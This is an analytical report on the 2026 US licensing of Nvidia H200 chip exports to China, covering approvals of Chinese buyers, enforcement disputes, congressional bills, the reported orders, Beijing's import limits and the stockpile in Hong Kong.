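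At 8-bit precision, 75,000 H200s can do as many calculations per second as 33,000 B200s, so a single license could cover enough chips for a cluster at the lower end of the range used to train the biggest models. A wealthy company could also afford the roughly 50% premium that Khan and colleagues estimated for 8-bit training on H200s.

Lawmakers and expert witnesses fell between these two views at a House hearing on January 14, the day after BIS issued the rule. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that they doubted China would soon overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that wider access to American chips could greatly help its AI and military ambitions. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China would probably win the AI race if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" there.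 The administration can fairly reply that it proposed to allow sales only under conditions.

The totals also overstate the gain if, as Phillips-Robins expected, some H200s only replace Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An H200 in Shanghai that replaces a rented Blackwell chip in Malaysia adds little to what its owner can do, but it moves the computing power to where the United States has less control over it.

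The first premise is therefore mostly right about the national balance at the volumes BIS approved. It's weaker about individual developers, because the largest buyers could get enough chips to train powerful models.

### Civilian buyers and the Chinese military

The companies that want H200s are mostly known for shopping, social media, search and cars, but critics worry that their work will reach the Chinese military. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology, and Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked. AI chips are also general-purpose, so a company can use the same cluster to train a shopping assistant and a model that finds flaws in software.

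When his committee advanced a bill on chip security, Mast said that AI chips were driving events on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine and would shape decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On this view, any advantage for China is a military one, so no list of approved civilian buyers could make the sales safe.

The license records gave critics something more specific. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and BIS approved chips for all four. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the total, and said it raised the question of whether the Commerce Department had done "any serious national security review". His percentage is correct for approvals, though not necessarily for deliveries:

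| Company | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All four | 272,000, or 31% of the total |

These approvals did not clearly break the January rule. BIS barred companies on the Entity List and military users as export regulations define them. It did not bar companies on the Defense Department's separate list, which doesn't by itself prohibit exports. Some of the buyers joined that list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law. Being on the list also doesn't prove that a company would give its chips to the army. Still, the Defense Department named these companies as military while the Commerce Department cleared them to buy some of the most powerful chips legally available in China. The administration should explain that with more than a general assurance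 that it vets buyers.

The best reply to the military objection is that many military uses of AI, such as recognizing vehicles in drone footage, need far fewer than 75,000 chips. The Chinese army could run these on Huawei's chips or a small number of smuggled ones, so refusing to sell H200s to Tencent wouldn't prevent those uses. The sales matter more for uses that depend on very large models or on running many copies of them at once, including cyberattacks and intelligence analysis.

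For those uses, the army may not need access to the chips. If a Chinese company trains a better model on H200s and publishes it, the army can download it. The restriction on transferring weights seems intended to address this, but it applies only when a buyer or user rents out chips. Enforcing it would also require BIS to know which chips a company had used to train a model, which an outsider can't tell by examining the model.

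### Checking promises made in China

BIS said it would "routinely confirm" the accuracy of exporters' certifications, using whatever methods it thought appropriate. It can check the conditions that concern the United States fairly easily, because Nvidia has records of its American shipments and BIS can visit an American testing laboratory. The conditions on use are much harder to check. American officials can't inspect a Chinese data center without Beijing's consent, and even inside one they would see the servers but not what each customer was doing with them.

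Most of the information about buyers therefore reaches BIS through the exporter, who profits from the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Some of the ratings should have been higher, given how different the buyers were and how often people had smuggled Nvidia's chips into China.

Mast called two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, suspected "smuggling fronts". *The New York Times* had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment. Mast did not claim that BIS had approved sales through them, only that it would be a serious concern "if" it had. But even an application that BIS refused would be some evidence of how carefully Nvidia had checked its partners.

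Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told CNBC that the review had taken more than half a year and that approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The company told the *Washington Examiner* that all its H200 shipments had been legal and authorized. AMD said it complied with US export law. These statements are consistent with the critics' main worry, which is about what happens after a legal shipment arrives.

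The threat of losing future supplies gives buyers some reason to keep their promises. Tencent could lose a great deal if American officials caught it lending H200s to the Chinese army. But the threat works only if Washington is willing to carry it out, and the administration's handling of suspected smuggling in 2026 casts doubt on that.

The main case concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia that the US government suspected of helping China get restricted chips. Citing six unnamed high-level sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump had approved action in May, August and November against companies suspected of diverting chips, but that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted. One source said Lutnick had warned Trump that new controls would "start a trade war with China". A Commerce Department spokeswoman denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted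 Lutnick over the delay, and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

Bessent then confirmed part of the dispute in public. He told CNBC on November 13 that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months supported adding Megaspeed to an export control list, according to AP's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He also said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". Taken literally, that would exclude the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 and which Trump had approved. Bessent may have meant the Hopper generation as a whole. Either way, his description of the policy didn't match the rule BIS was applying. Megaspeed said it took US export law "extremely seriously", and had earlier said there was no evidence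 of illegal exports.

The dispute was about smuggling, not licensed H200s, so it doesn't show that any approved buyer broke its promises. But it bears on the third premise, because if several departments and the president favored action against a suspected smuggler and months still passed without any, buyers of licensed chips had less reason to fear punishment.

On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's computing power in third countries. BIS emphasized that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department also restricted seven Asian companies. Enforcement was therefore possible, but it took a political crisis to prompt it.

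### The report that Kessler rushed approvals

How well case-by-case review works depends on the officials who carry it out. Under the rule, BIS and "reviewing agencies" would decide together whether to approve each license, so other departments could raise risks that the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, might overlook.

The day the House committee published the license records, a news report suggested that Kessler had weakened this safeguard. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said he had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of those people said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

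Stanciuc's account includes no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department. CNBC asked a BIS spokesperson about the license records that same day, and the response was the closest to an official answer. The spokesperson said licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies" and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. This doesn't contradict the report, because Kessler could have consulted other departments and then overruled them.

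The report's sources are anonymous, and overruling an objection isn't always wrong, since a department might object to every sale to China on principle. Rizzo said the reviews took more than half a year, which suggests they weren't rushed, although an official could rush the end of a slow process. Citing the number of chips that BIS hadn't approved, Rasgon said it didn't sound as if officials were approving everything "willy nilly". But that number might reflect the 50% cap more than careful screening, because to ship all 3.4 million chips, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to ship 6.8 million of the same models to American users.

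The departments' written objections would settle much of this. If they concerned particular buyers, Kessler's reported orders would be serious evidence against the claim that the government vets sales properly. If they were general objections to selling H200s, he was arguably just applying Trump's policy.

### How Congress responded

Lawmakers from both parties had been trying to gain more control over the sales since Trump announced them. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate committees that oversee export controls, demanded that Kessler provide records of the planned sales, according to Meeks's office. They relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the Commerce Department to give such information to committee leaders who ask for it. Mast's committee later used the same law to publish the license records. Meeks said the records showed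 that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

Mast introduced the main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, on December 19, 2025. It would treat chip sales to adversaries somewhat like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before allowing exports of any chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

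The White House opposed the bill. According to ArcaMax, Sacks shared a post on X claiming that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and added "Correct". The objection has some merit, because a president who can approve or stop sales quickly has more to bargain with in trade talks than one who must wait for Congress. But the same flexibility makes it easier to trade security for other goals, as the bill's supporters feared.

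Mast's committee still advanced the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported. In July, Senator Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act the year before, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

A scandal at Nvidia then gave the bill and several related ones much more support. Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting to an affair with a business executive who had worked for Megaspeed and whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied that she was a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that day that Congress was moving toward a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump assured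 it that he posed no risk to national security. The scandal made lawmakers much less willing to rely on Nvidia's assurances, though it isn't evidence of whether an H200 is dangerous in Tencent's hands.

By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed them the day before. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico describing his endorsement as significant. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the package.

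| Bill | What it would do | Effect on H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | BIS could still approve them case by case, but Congress could intervene |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Easier to detect chips that leave an approved data center |
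| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines made by ASML and Tokyo Electron | None directly |

Congress was therefore not close to banning the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law the administration's distinction between the H200 and Blackwell, and add a check on individual licenses. That check's strength would depend on what Congress must do to block a sale. If both houses have to pass a resolution that the president can veto, as with arms sales, a president determined to sell would usually get his way.

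The Chip Security Act deals more directly with the weakest part of the administration's case. If H200s reported their location, American officials would not have to take a buyer's word that the chips were still in its data center. Nvidia had already announced on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. At a Senate hearing three days later, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

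Tracking would not show how a chip is used, since Tencent can let anyone use a chip that stays in its data center. Tracking could also make H200s harder to sell. Chinese officials were already worried about tampering, and a legal requirement to report each chip's location would give them another reason to prefer Huawei's chips.

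## The reported orders for more than two million H200s

Chinese companies seem to have wanted far more H200s than the US government was willing to let them buy. On December 31, 2025, two weeks before BIS issued the January rule, Reuters reported that the companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. The figure comes from two anonymous sources, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

### What Reuters reported

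Reuters spoke to five people, who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. In the version of the story that BNN Bloomberg carried, the sourcing varies by claim.

| Claim | Who said it |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 | Two people |
| Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock | Two people |
| About 100,000 of those were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an ordinary processor | One person |
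| Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more, and work would probably start in the second quarter of 2026 | One person |
| Each chip would cost around $27,000, depending on the customer and the size of the order | "The sources" |

Most of the orders came from major internet companies, but Reuters did not say which ones or whether they had signed contracts. Nvidia replied that it "continuously manages its supply chain" and gave its assurance about American customers. TSMC declined to comment.

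On January 8, Reuters reported, citing two people, that Nvidia was requiring customers to pay in full when they placed an order, with no right to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. One of them said Nvidia had sometimes accepted a deposit from Chinese customers in the past, and would now take insurance or other assets as security only in special cases. Nvidia had lost billions of dollars on unsold H20s in 2025, but under the reported terms, its customers would bear the loss if Beijing refused to let the H200s in.

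Nvidia denied the reported payment terms five days later, according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). A spokesperson said that the company did not require upfront payment and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", which contradicts both the reported demand for full payment and the reported ban on refunds. The denial did not address the number of orders.

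### How the orders compare with other figures

At $27,000 each, two million H200s would cost $54 billion, more than twice the $25.0 billion that Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in fiscal 2025.

Other figures from the same weeks were much smaller. Nvidia had told Chinese clients it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales to China could bring in $10 billion a year if Beijing accepted the chips, Asianet Newsable reported. In January, sources told the Financial Times that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from China, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments*.

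| Figure | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| First shipments, planned for February | 40,000 to 80,000 | $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of annual sales | about 370,000 | $10 billion |
| Nvidia's stock | 700,000 | $18.9 billion |
| Orders Nvidia expected, according to the Financial Times | more than 1 million | more than $27 billion |
| Orders reported by Reuters | more than 2 million | more than $54 billion |

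The first shipments are consistent with the orders, because Nvidia planned to send a first batch from stock and more later. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate is harder to reconcile with the orders because it is less than a fifth of $54 billion. It came out in mid-December, before Reuters reported the price or the orders, and its analysts may have assumed that the US or Chinese government would limit sales. The Financial Times figure is the closest comparison, and it is about half as large.

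Reports about individual buyers also make two million look high. Reuters cited a *South China Morning Post* report that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales. An eight-chip H200 module cost about 1.5 million yuan, so that budget would buy at most about 530,000 H200s. According to Asia Times, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had each told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000. If they wanted only slightly more than that, other companies must have ordered about 1.6 million. That is possible, but ByteDance and Alibaba are among the richest buyers in China.

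### Whether the orders were firm

Companies use "order" for commitments of very different strength. An order is firm if the buyer has signed a contract and paid. It is conditional if the buyer has agreed to take the chips once both governments approve, and the seller may never deliver any. A buyer may also ask for more than it needs because it expects a shortage. For example, a company that needs 100,000 chips but expects to get half of what it requests will ask for 200,000. If every company does this, orders will be double real demand.

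Chinese companies had good reason to ask for more H200s than they needed. According to The Standard's *ByteDance Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light*, Nvidia was making very few H200s in December, and Chinese regulators had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they would need. A company that expects officials to ration a product is likely to give them a high number.

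The payment terms that Reuters described would be strong evidence against this kind of padding, because an extra 100,000 chips would cost a company $2.7 billion it could not get back. But Reuters reported what Nvidia was demanding, not that anyone had paid for two million chips. If Nvidia's denial is accurate, buyers risked much less by ordering too many. Because the terms are disputed, they don't show whether the orders were firm.

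The timing suggests most of the orders were conditional. On December 22, Reuters reported that Nvidia would not open orders for newly made H200s until the second quarter of 2026. If so, it was not yet formally taking orders for about 1.3 million of the two million chips. In early January, Beijing asked some companies to pause their orders while it decided how many Chinese chips they would have to buy with each H200. On January 23, Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) reported that officials had cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to discuss the amounts they would need. Companies still discussing amounts in late January had probably not made binding commitments in December.

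Huang's statements fit this reading. At the Consumer Electronics Show in January, he called Chinese demand "very high" but declined to give volume targets, Tom's Hardware reported. He said purchase orders would show that Beijing had allowed its companies to buy. In March, he said Nvidia had received such orders from "many customers" in China and called this "new news", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*. He again gave no total. He probably would not have called the orders new if Nvidia had held formal purchase orders for two million chips since December.

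Nvidia did take the demand seriously enough to spend money on it. By early March, it had obtained about 250,000 newly made H200s, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It then reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval and moved the manufacturing capacity to its new Rubin chips. Huang announced a restart later that month. The 250,000 chips were less than a fifth of what Nvidia needed to fill the reported orders. Nvidia probably would not have stopped production if it had two million prepaid orders.

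The two million figure is best read as the number of chips Chinese companies said they would buy at about $27,000 each if both governments let them. Real demand was probably lower, though the Financial Times report and ByteDance's budget suggest it was still at least in the high hundreds of thousands. Later articles that repeat the figure add little support, because they mostly cite the original Reuters story.

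### Whether the January rule allowed two million

The reported orders came before BIS published the 50% cap, so the buyers could not have taken it into account. To send two million H200s to China under the cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped four million to American users. Nvidia has to tell BIS how many it has shipped to American users when it applies for a license, but it does not publish H200 sales.

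Outside estimates of H200 sales are far below four million. CNAS starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. Because the H200 reached customers later, CNAS counts two million of them as H200s and assumes that 85% of the H200s went to American users. The Institute for Progress uses the same data but assumes 75%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States alone.

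| Estimate | H200s shipped to US users | Most that China could buy | Share of two million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | about 1.6 million | about 790,000 | 39% |
| CNAS | 1.7 million | 850,000 | 43% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | about 2 million | about 1 million | 50% |
| Needed to fill the orders | 4 million | 2 million | 100% |

These estimates involve some guesswork about how many of the chips were H200s and where they went, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the cap would reach two million only if nearly every H100 and H200 that Nvidia had ever sold were an H200 in the United States.

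Nvidia could not have expected the cap to rise to two million either. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used Nvidia's 2024 production to predict that the cap would at first grow by 150,000 chips a quarter. More recent sales figures suggest much slower growth. According to the Institute for Progress, combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if Americans bought 23,000 H200s every quarter, the cap would grow by only 11,500 a quarter and would take 25 years to get from 850,000 to two million.

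Saif Khan, a technology official in the Biden White House, gave a higher estimate. He told Reuters the rule would allow about two million chips "like the H200" (*US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*, 2026). He may have been counting other models, since each has its own cap. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Nvidia could sell China another million H100s, which would bring the total to two million. But buyers had asked for H200s. CNAS also expected the administration to license only chips on which it could collect the 25% tariff, and the H100 is not one of them.

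The rule's conditions on American supply were another obstacle. The Institute for Progress found little public evidence that selling H200s from stock would take chips away from American customers, but strong evidence that making new ones would. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock, almost enough to reach the lower estimates of the cap. The remaining 1.3 million chips ordered would have required new production.

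Even sales from stock could disadvantage American buyers if Chinese companies got a lower price. The Institute for Progress compares the $27,000 price with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets, but notes that some customers could reportedly buy H200s for as little as $17,000. BIS would need Nvidia's private prices to know whether any American company would have bought those chips for $27,000.

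In March, the administration considered a further limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). At that limit, Nvidia would need at least 27 customers to sell two million H200s. Bloomberg reported that AMD's chips would count toward the same limit, but the licenses BIS later approved allowed some companies to buy 75,000 from each chipmaker.

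Under the January rule, Nvidia could therefore have filled at most about half of the orders, mostly from stock. CNAS pointed out that the administration could have relaxed the cap without asking Congress, but the buyers had no promise that it would.

### What the orders imply for each side

Supporters can read the orders as proof that Chinese companies still want American hardware, and the prices support that reading better than the total does. Nvidia was asking about 25% more for an H200 module than it had for an H20 module, but the H200 is roughly six times as powerful. Gray-market buyers in China were paying even more, over 1.75 million yuan for eight H200s. Licensed sales at 1.5 million yuan for the same number could take business from smugglers, and BIS would at least know who the first buyer was.

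However, strong demand for H200s doesn't show that Chinese companies would buy fewer Huawei chips. They wanted H200s largely for training, for which Chinese chips were less capable. If Beijing made companies buy Chinese chips with every H200, American sales could even guarantee customers for Huawei.

Critics use the same orders to gauge how much the sales could help Chinese AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that two million H200s would match all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under CNAS's lower estimate of OpenAI's computing power, the chips would provide about twice as much as OpenAI had.

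The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in January that one million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%. This implies that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of only 400,000 H200s that year. Epoch AI later estimated much higher Chinese production, and on its figures even two million H200s would add about 180%. The early warnings probably overstated the relative increase, but two million H200s would still have nearly tripled China's new supply of computing power.

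Supporters and critics of the sales can't easily cite the figure without helping each other's case. If the orders were real, Nvidia lost a large market when it could not fill them, but filling them would have given China a very large amount of computing power. If buyers inflated the orders, both the lost revenue and the danger were smaller. Critics also need to account for BIS's January rule, because the orders reflect Chinese demand before the rule set a limit that would have stopped at least half of the sales.

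## What happened to the sales during 2026

The 50% cap mattered little in 2026, because the Chinese government let in far fewer H200s than the cap allowed. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, but known deliveries to the mainland totaled only a few tens of thousands by November, when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips.

### From the January block to the first deliveries

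In January, the month BIS opened the licensing route, Chinese customs officials told import agents that H200s could not enter the country. Within weeks, Beijing partly relented and, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*, gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total during a visit by Huang. Other companies were waiting for later approvals, and it was unclear how Beijing had chosen the first three.

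An equal split of the 400,000 chips would have given each company about 133,000, but BIS later licensed Nvidia to sell each only 75,000.

In late February, Nvidia said the US government had approved small amounts of H200 products for Chinese customers, but that it didn't know whether China would let them in, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*. Huang sounded more confident on March 17, when he announced that production was restarting and told reporters, "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200." But in May, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, Nvidia had not delivered any.

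Deliveries had started by July 14, when Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin quotes him calling the quantity sent to the mainland and Hong Kong "trivial". By then, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD.

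Kessler was facing lawmakers who thought the sales were dangerous, and the low number was a fair answer to them. It was less helpful to the case for the policy, because Nvidia can't take business from Huawei or earn money with chips that never arrive.

The Commerce Department was still approving buyers. On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and two other companies had won permission to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. Meeks complained that the department had not added a Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China.

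Reuters reported in June that the department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Its two sources said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. This is indirect evidence that relations with China also influenced the H200 decision.

The first sizable deliveries came in the summer. On August 18, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies might soon get similar amounts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The newspaper said the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The license records, which run only to May, list 75,000 Nvidia chips per company, so the higher figure may include later approvals.

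### Why Beijing held the chips back

The best evidence about Beijing's reasons comes from anonymous sources, since the two Chinese ministries Reuters asked for comment did not respond. The sources say Beijing wanted some H200s but did not want Chinese companies to rely on them.

In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but that Beijing wanted them to favor Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that summarizes The Information's story. That would be less than half of what Beijing had reportedly approved for three companies in January.

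Dividing the work this way makes sense for a country with a weak but growing chip industry. Chinese chips have done worst at training. Inference is easier to spread across many smaller groups of chips, and Huawei already makes the 950PR for some of that work. Companies need more inference as they gain users, so reserving inference for Chinese chips gives Huawei a large and growing market.

Beijing's approach also limits how much the H200 can tie developers to CUDA. A company that trains a model on Nvidia's chips and runs it on Huawei's must also make it work with Huawei's CANN software. The dependence argument was based on the assumption that buying American chips would keep developers away from Chinese software, but under Beijing's approach they would use both CUDA and CANN.

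Beijing's earlier reluctance had been explained in three ways: it was protecting Huawei, holding out for better chips, or worried about hidden controls. The rules for training and inference best fit the Huawei explanation. If Beijing had mainly feared hidden controls, it would hardly have let its leading developers train their most valuable models on H200s. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but that doesn't explain why it would treat training and inference differently.

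Protecting Huawei meant higher prices for other Chinese companies. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, one of Reuters' sources said. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Including the server's processors, networking and other parts, it works out to about $111,000 per H200, while Nvidia was reportedly charging $27,000 for the chip alone. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

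These prices suggest that Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's chips and that Beijing was willing to make them go without. The prices also gave smugglers a strong incentive. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had already reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

The Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow, and that regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

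The January rule probably made Hong Kong the obvious destination. The rule eased licensing only for chips going to China or Macau, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Hong Kong was therefore one of the few places that suited both governments.

Hong Kong can't power the H200s, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station, before counting cooling and other equipment.

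In early November, H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips, another source said, but Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes.

The reported numbers differ so much partly because they refer to different stages of a sale.

| Stage | Chips | When |
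|---|---|---|
| Companies asked BIS for permission to sell (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million | By November |
| BIS approved (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 | December 2025 to May |
| Beijing reportedly approved for three companies | More than 400,000 | January |
| Beijing might approve in total, as reported later | Fewer than 200,000 | July |
| Companies had in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters | About 600,000 | Early November |
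| Nvidia's licensed revenue would pay for, at $27,000 each | About 89,000 | Quarter to October 25 |
| ByteDance and Tencent had received | About 20,000 | August |

The Hong Kong figure is plausible given Nvidia's supply. The company reportedly started the year with 700,000 H200s in stock and had obtained another 250,000 by March. The figure is also below the number of chips BIS had approved, but it is very hard to reconcile with what Nvidia told its investors.

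### Nvidia's revenue and the end of shipments

On November 17, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products to China in the quarter that ended October 25. Kress had also replaced Huang as interim chief executive days earlier. The sales would equal about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, or about 67,000 at $36,000 each if Nvidia had passed on the whole 25% tariff.

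Either number is well above the known deliveries to the mainland. At the lower price, for example, five companies could have each received 10,000 chips, and another 39,000 could have gone to Hong Kong. But 600,000 chips at $27,000 each would have cost $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported. To match that figure, Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each.

Sales in earlier quarters can't explain the difference. Nvidia's first fiscal quarter ended in April, before it had delivered any H200s to China. Its second ended on July 26, 12 days after Kessler told Congress that a trivial number had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. To account for the rest of the stockpile, Nvidia would have had to sell more than 500,000 chips, worth almost $14 billion, in those 12 days or in the 12 days between the end of its October quarter and Reuters' report. Both are unlikely,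 because Nvidia's forecasts for the October quarter and the one after it included no revenue from data-center processors in China.

There are other possible explanations. Nvidia records a sale when the buyer takes control of the goods, so chips that it or a distributor was holding for customers might not yet have counted as sales. Some of the stock might have come from companies outside China, in which case Nvidia would not have recorded it as a licensed sale to China. Or Reuters' sources might have been wrong, perhaps because they counted chips that companies expected to receive.

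Nvidia's figure deserves more weight, because a listed company can face serious legal trouble for misstating its revenue, while the estimate for Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people. Customs records could help settle the question, because Nvidia would have owed about $4 billion in duty if it had sent 600,000 licensed H200s through the United States at $27,000 each.

Who owns the chips also determines who loses money if Beijing never lets them in. If Chinese companies have already paid, as the disputed payment terms from January would have required, they have billions of dollars tied up in chips they can't easily use. Otherwise, Nvidia or its distributors take the loss.

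In their best quarter, the licensed sales to China were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers. At that pace, they would have brought in $9.6 billion over a full year, close to the $10 billion that Bloomberg Intelligence had predicted in December 2025. That estimate had looked low next to orders for two million chips, but it was too high for the year as a whole.

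The sales also did better than Nvidia had expected. The company had forecast revenue of about $108.0 billion for the quarter, assuming no revenue from data-center processors in China, and beat that forecast by $7.8 billion. China accounted for almost a third of the difference.

According to Reuters, Kress then said that the sales had ended: "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had not withdrawn its approval, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the company was stopping despite it.

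Nvidia has not confirmed any of the possible explanations for the halt in sales, which include Beijing's restrictions, the stock already in Hong Kong, the scandal around Huang and pressure from Congress. The closest Nvidia came to commenting on the circumstances was a remark by Harvey Jones, its newly appointed first chair, that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The remark is general and could refer to the US or the Chinese government.

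### Who supplied the Chinese market

Chinese chipmakers gained from Nvidia's absence. Huang and Xu had both described how Nvidia lost its dominant share of the market. In August, James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it was "already too late for Nvidia" because Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the market.

Rough production estimates suggest that licensed H200s played a small part. China's own 2026 output was about 1.1 million H200-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures. If Nvidia sold 89,000 H200s to China, they would make up only about 7% of the combined total. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had been in use on the mainland instead, the share would have been about 35%.

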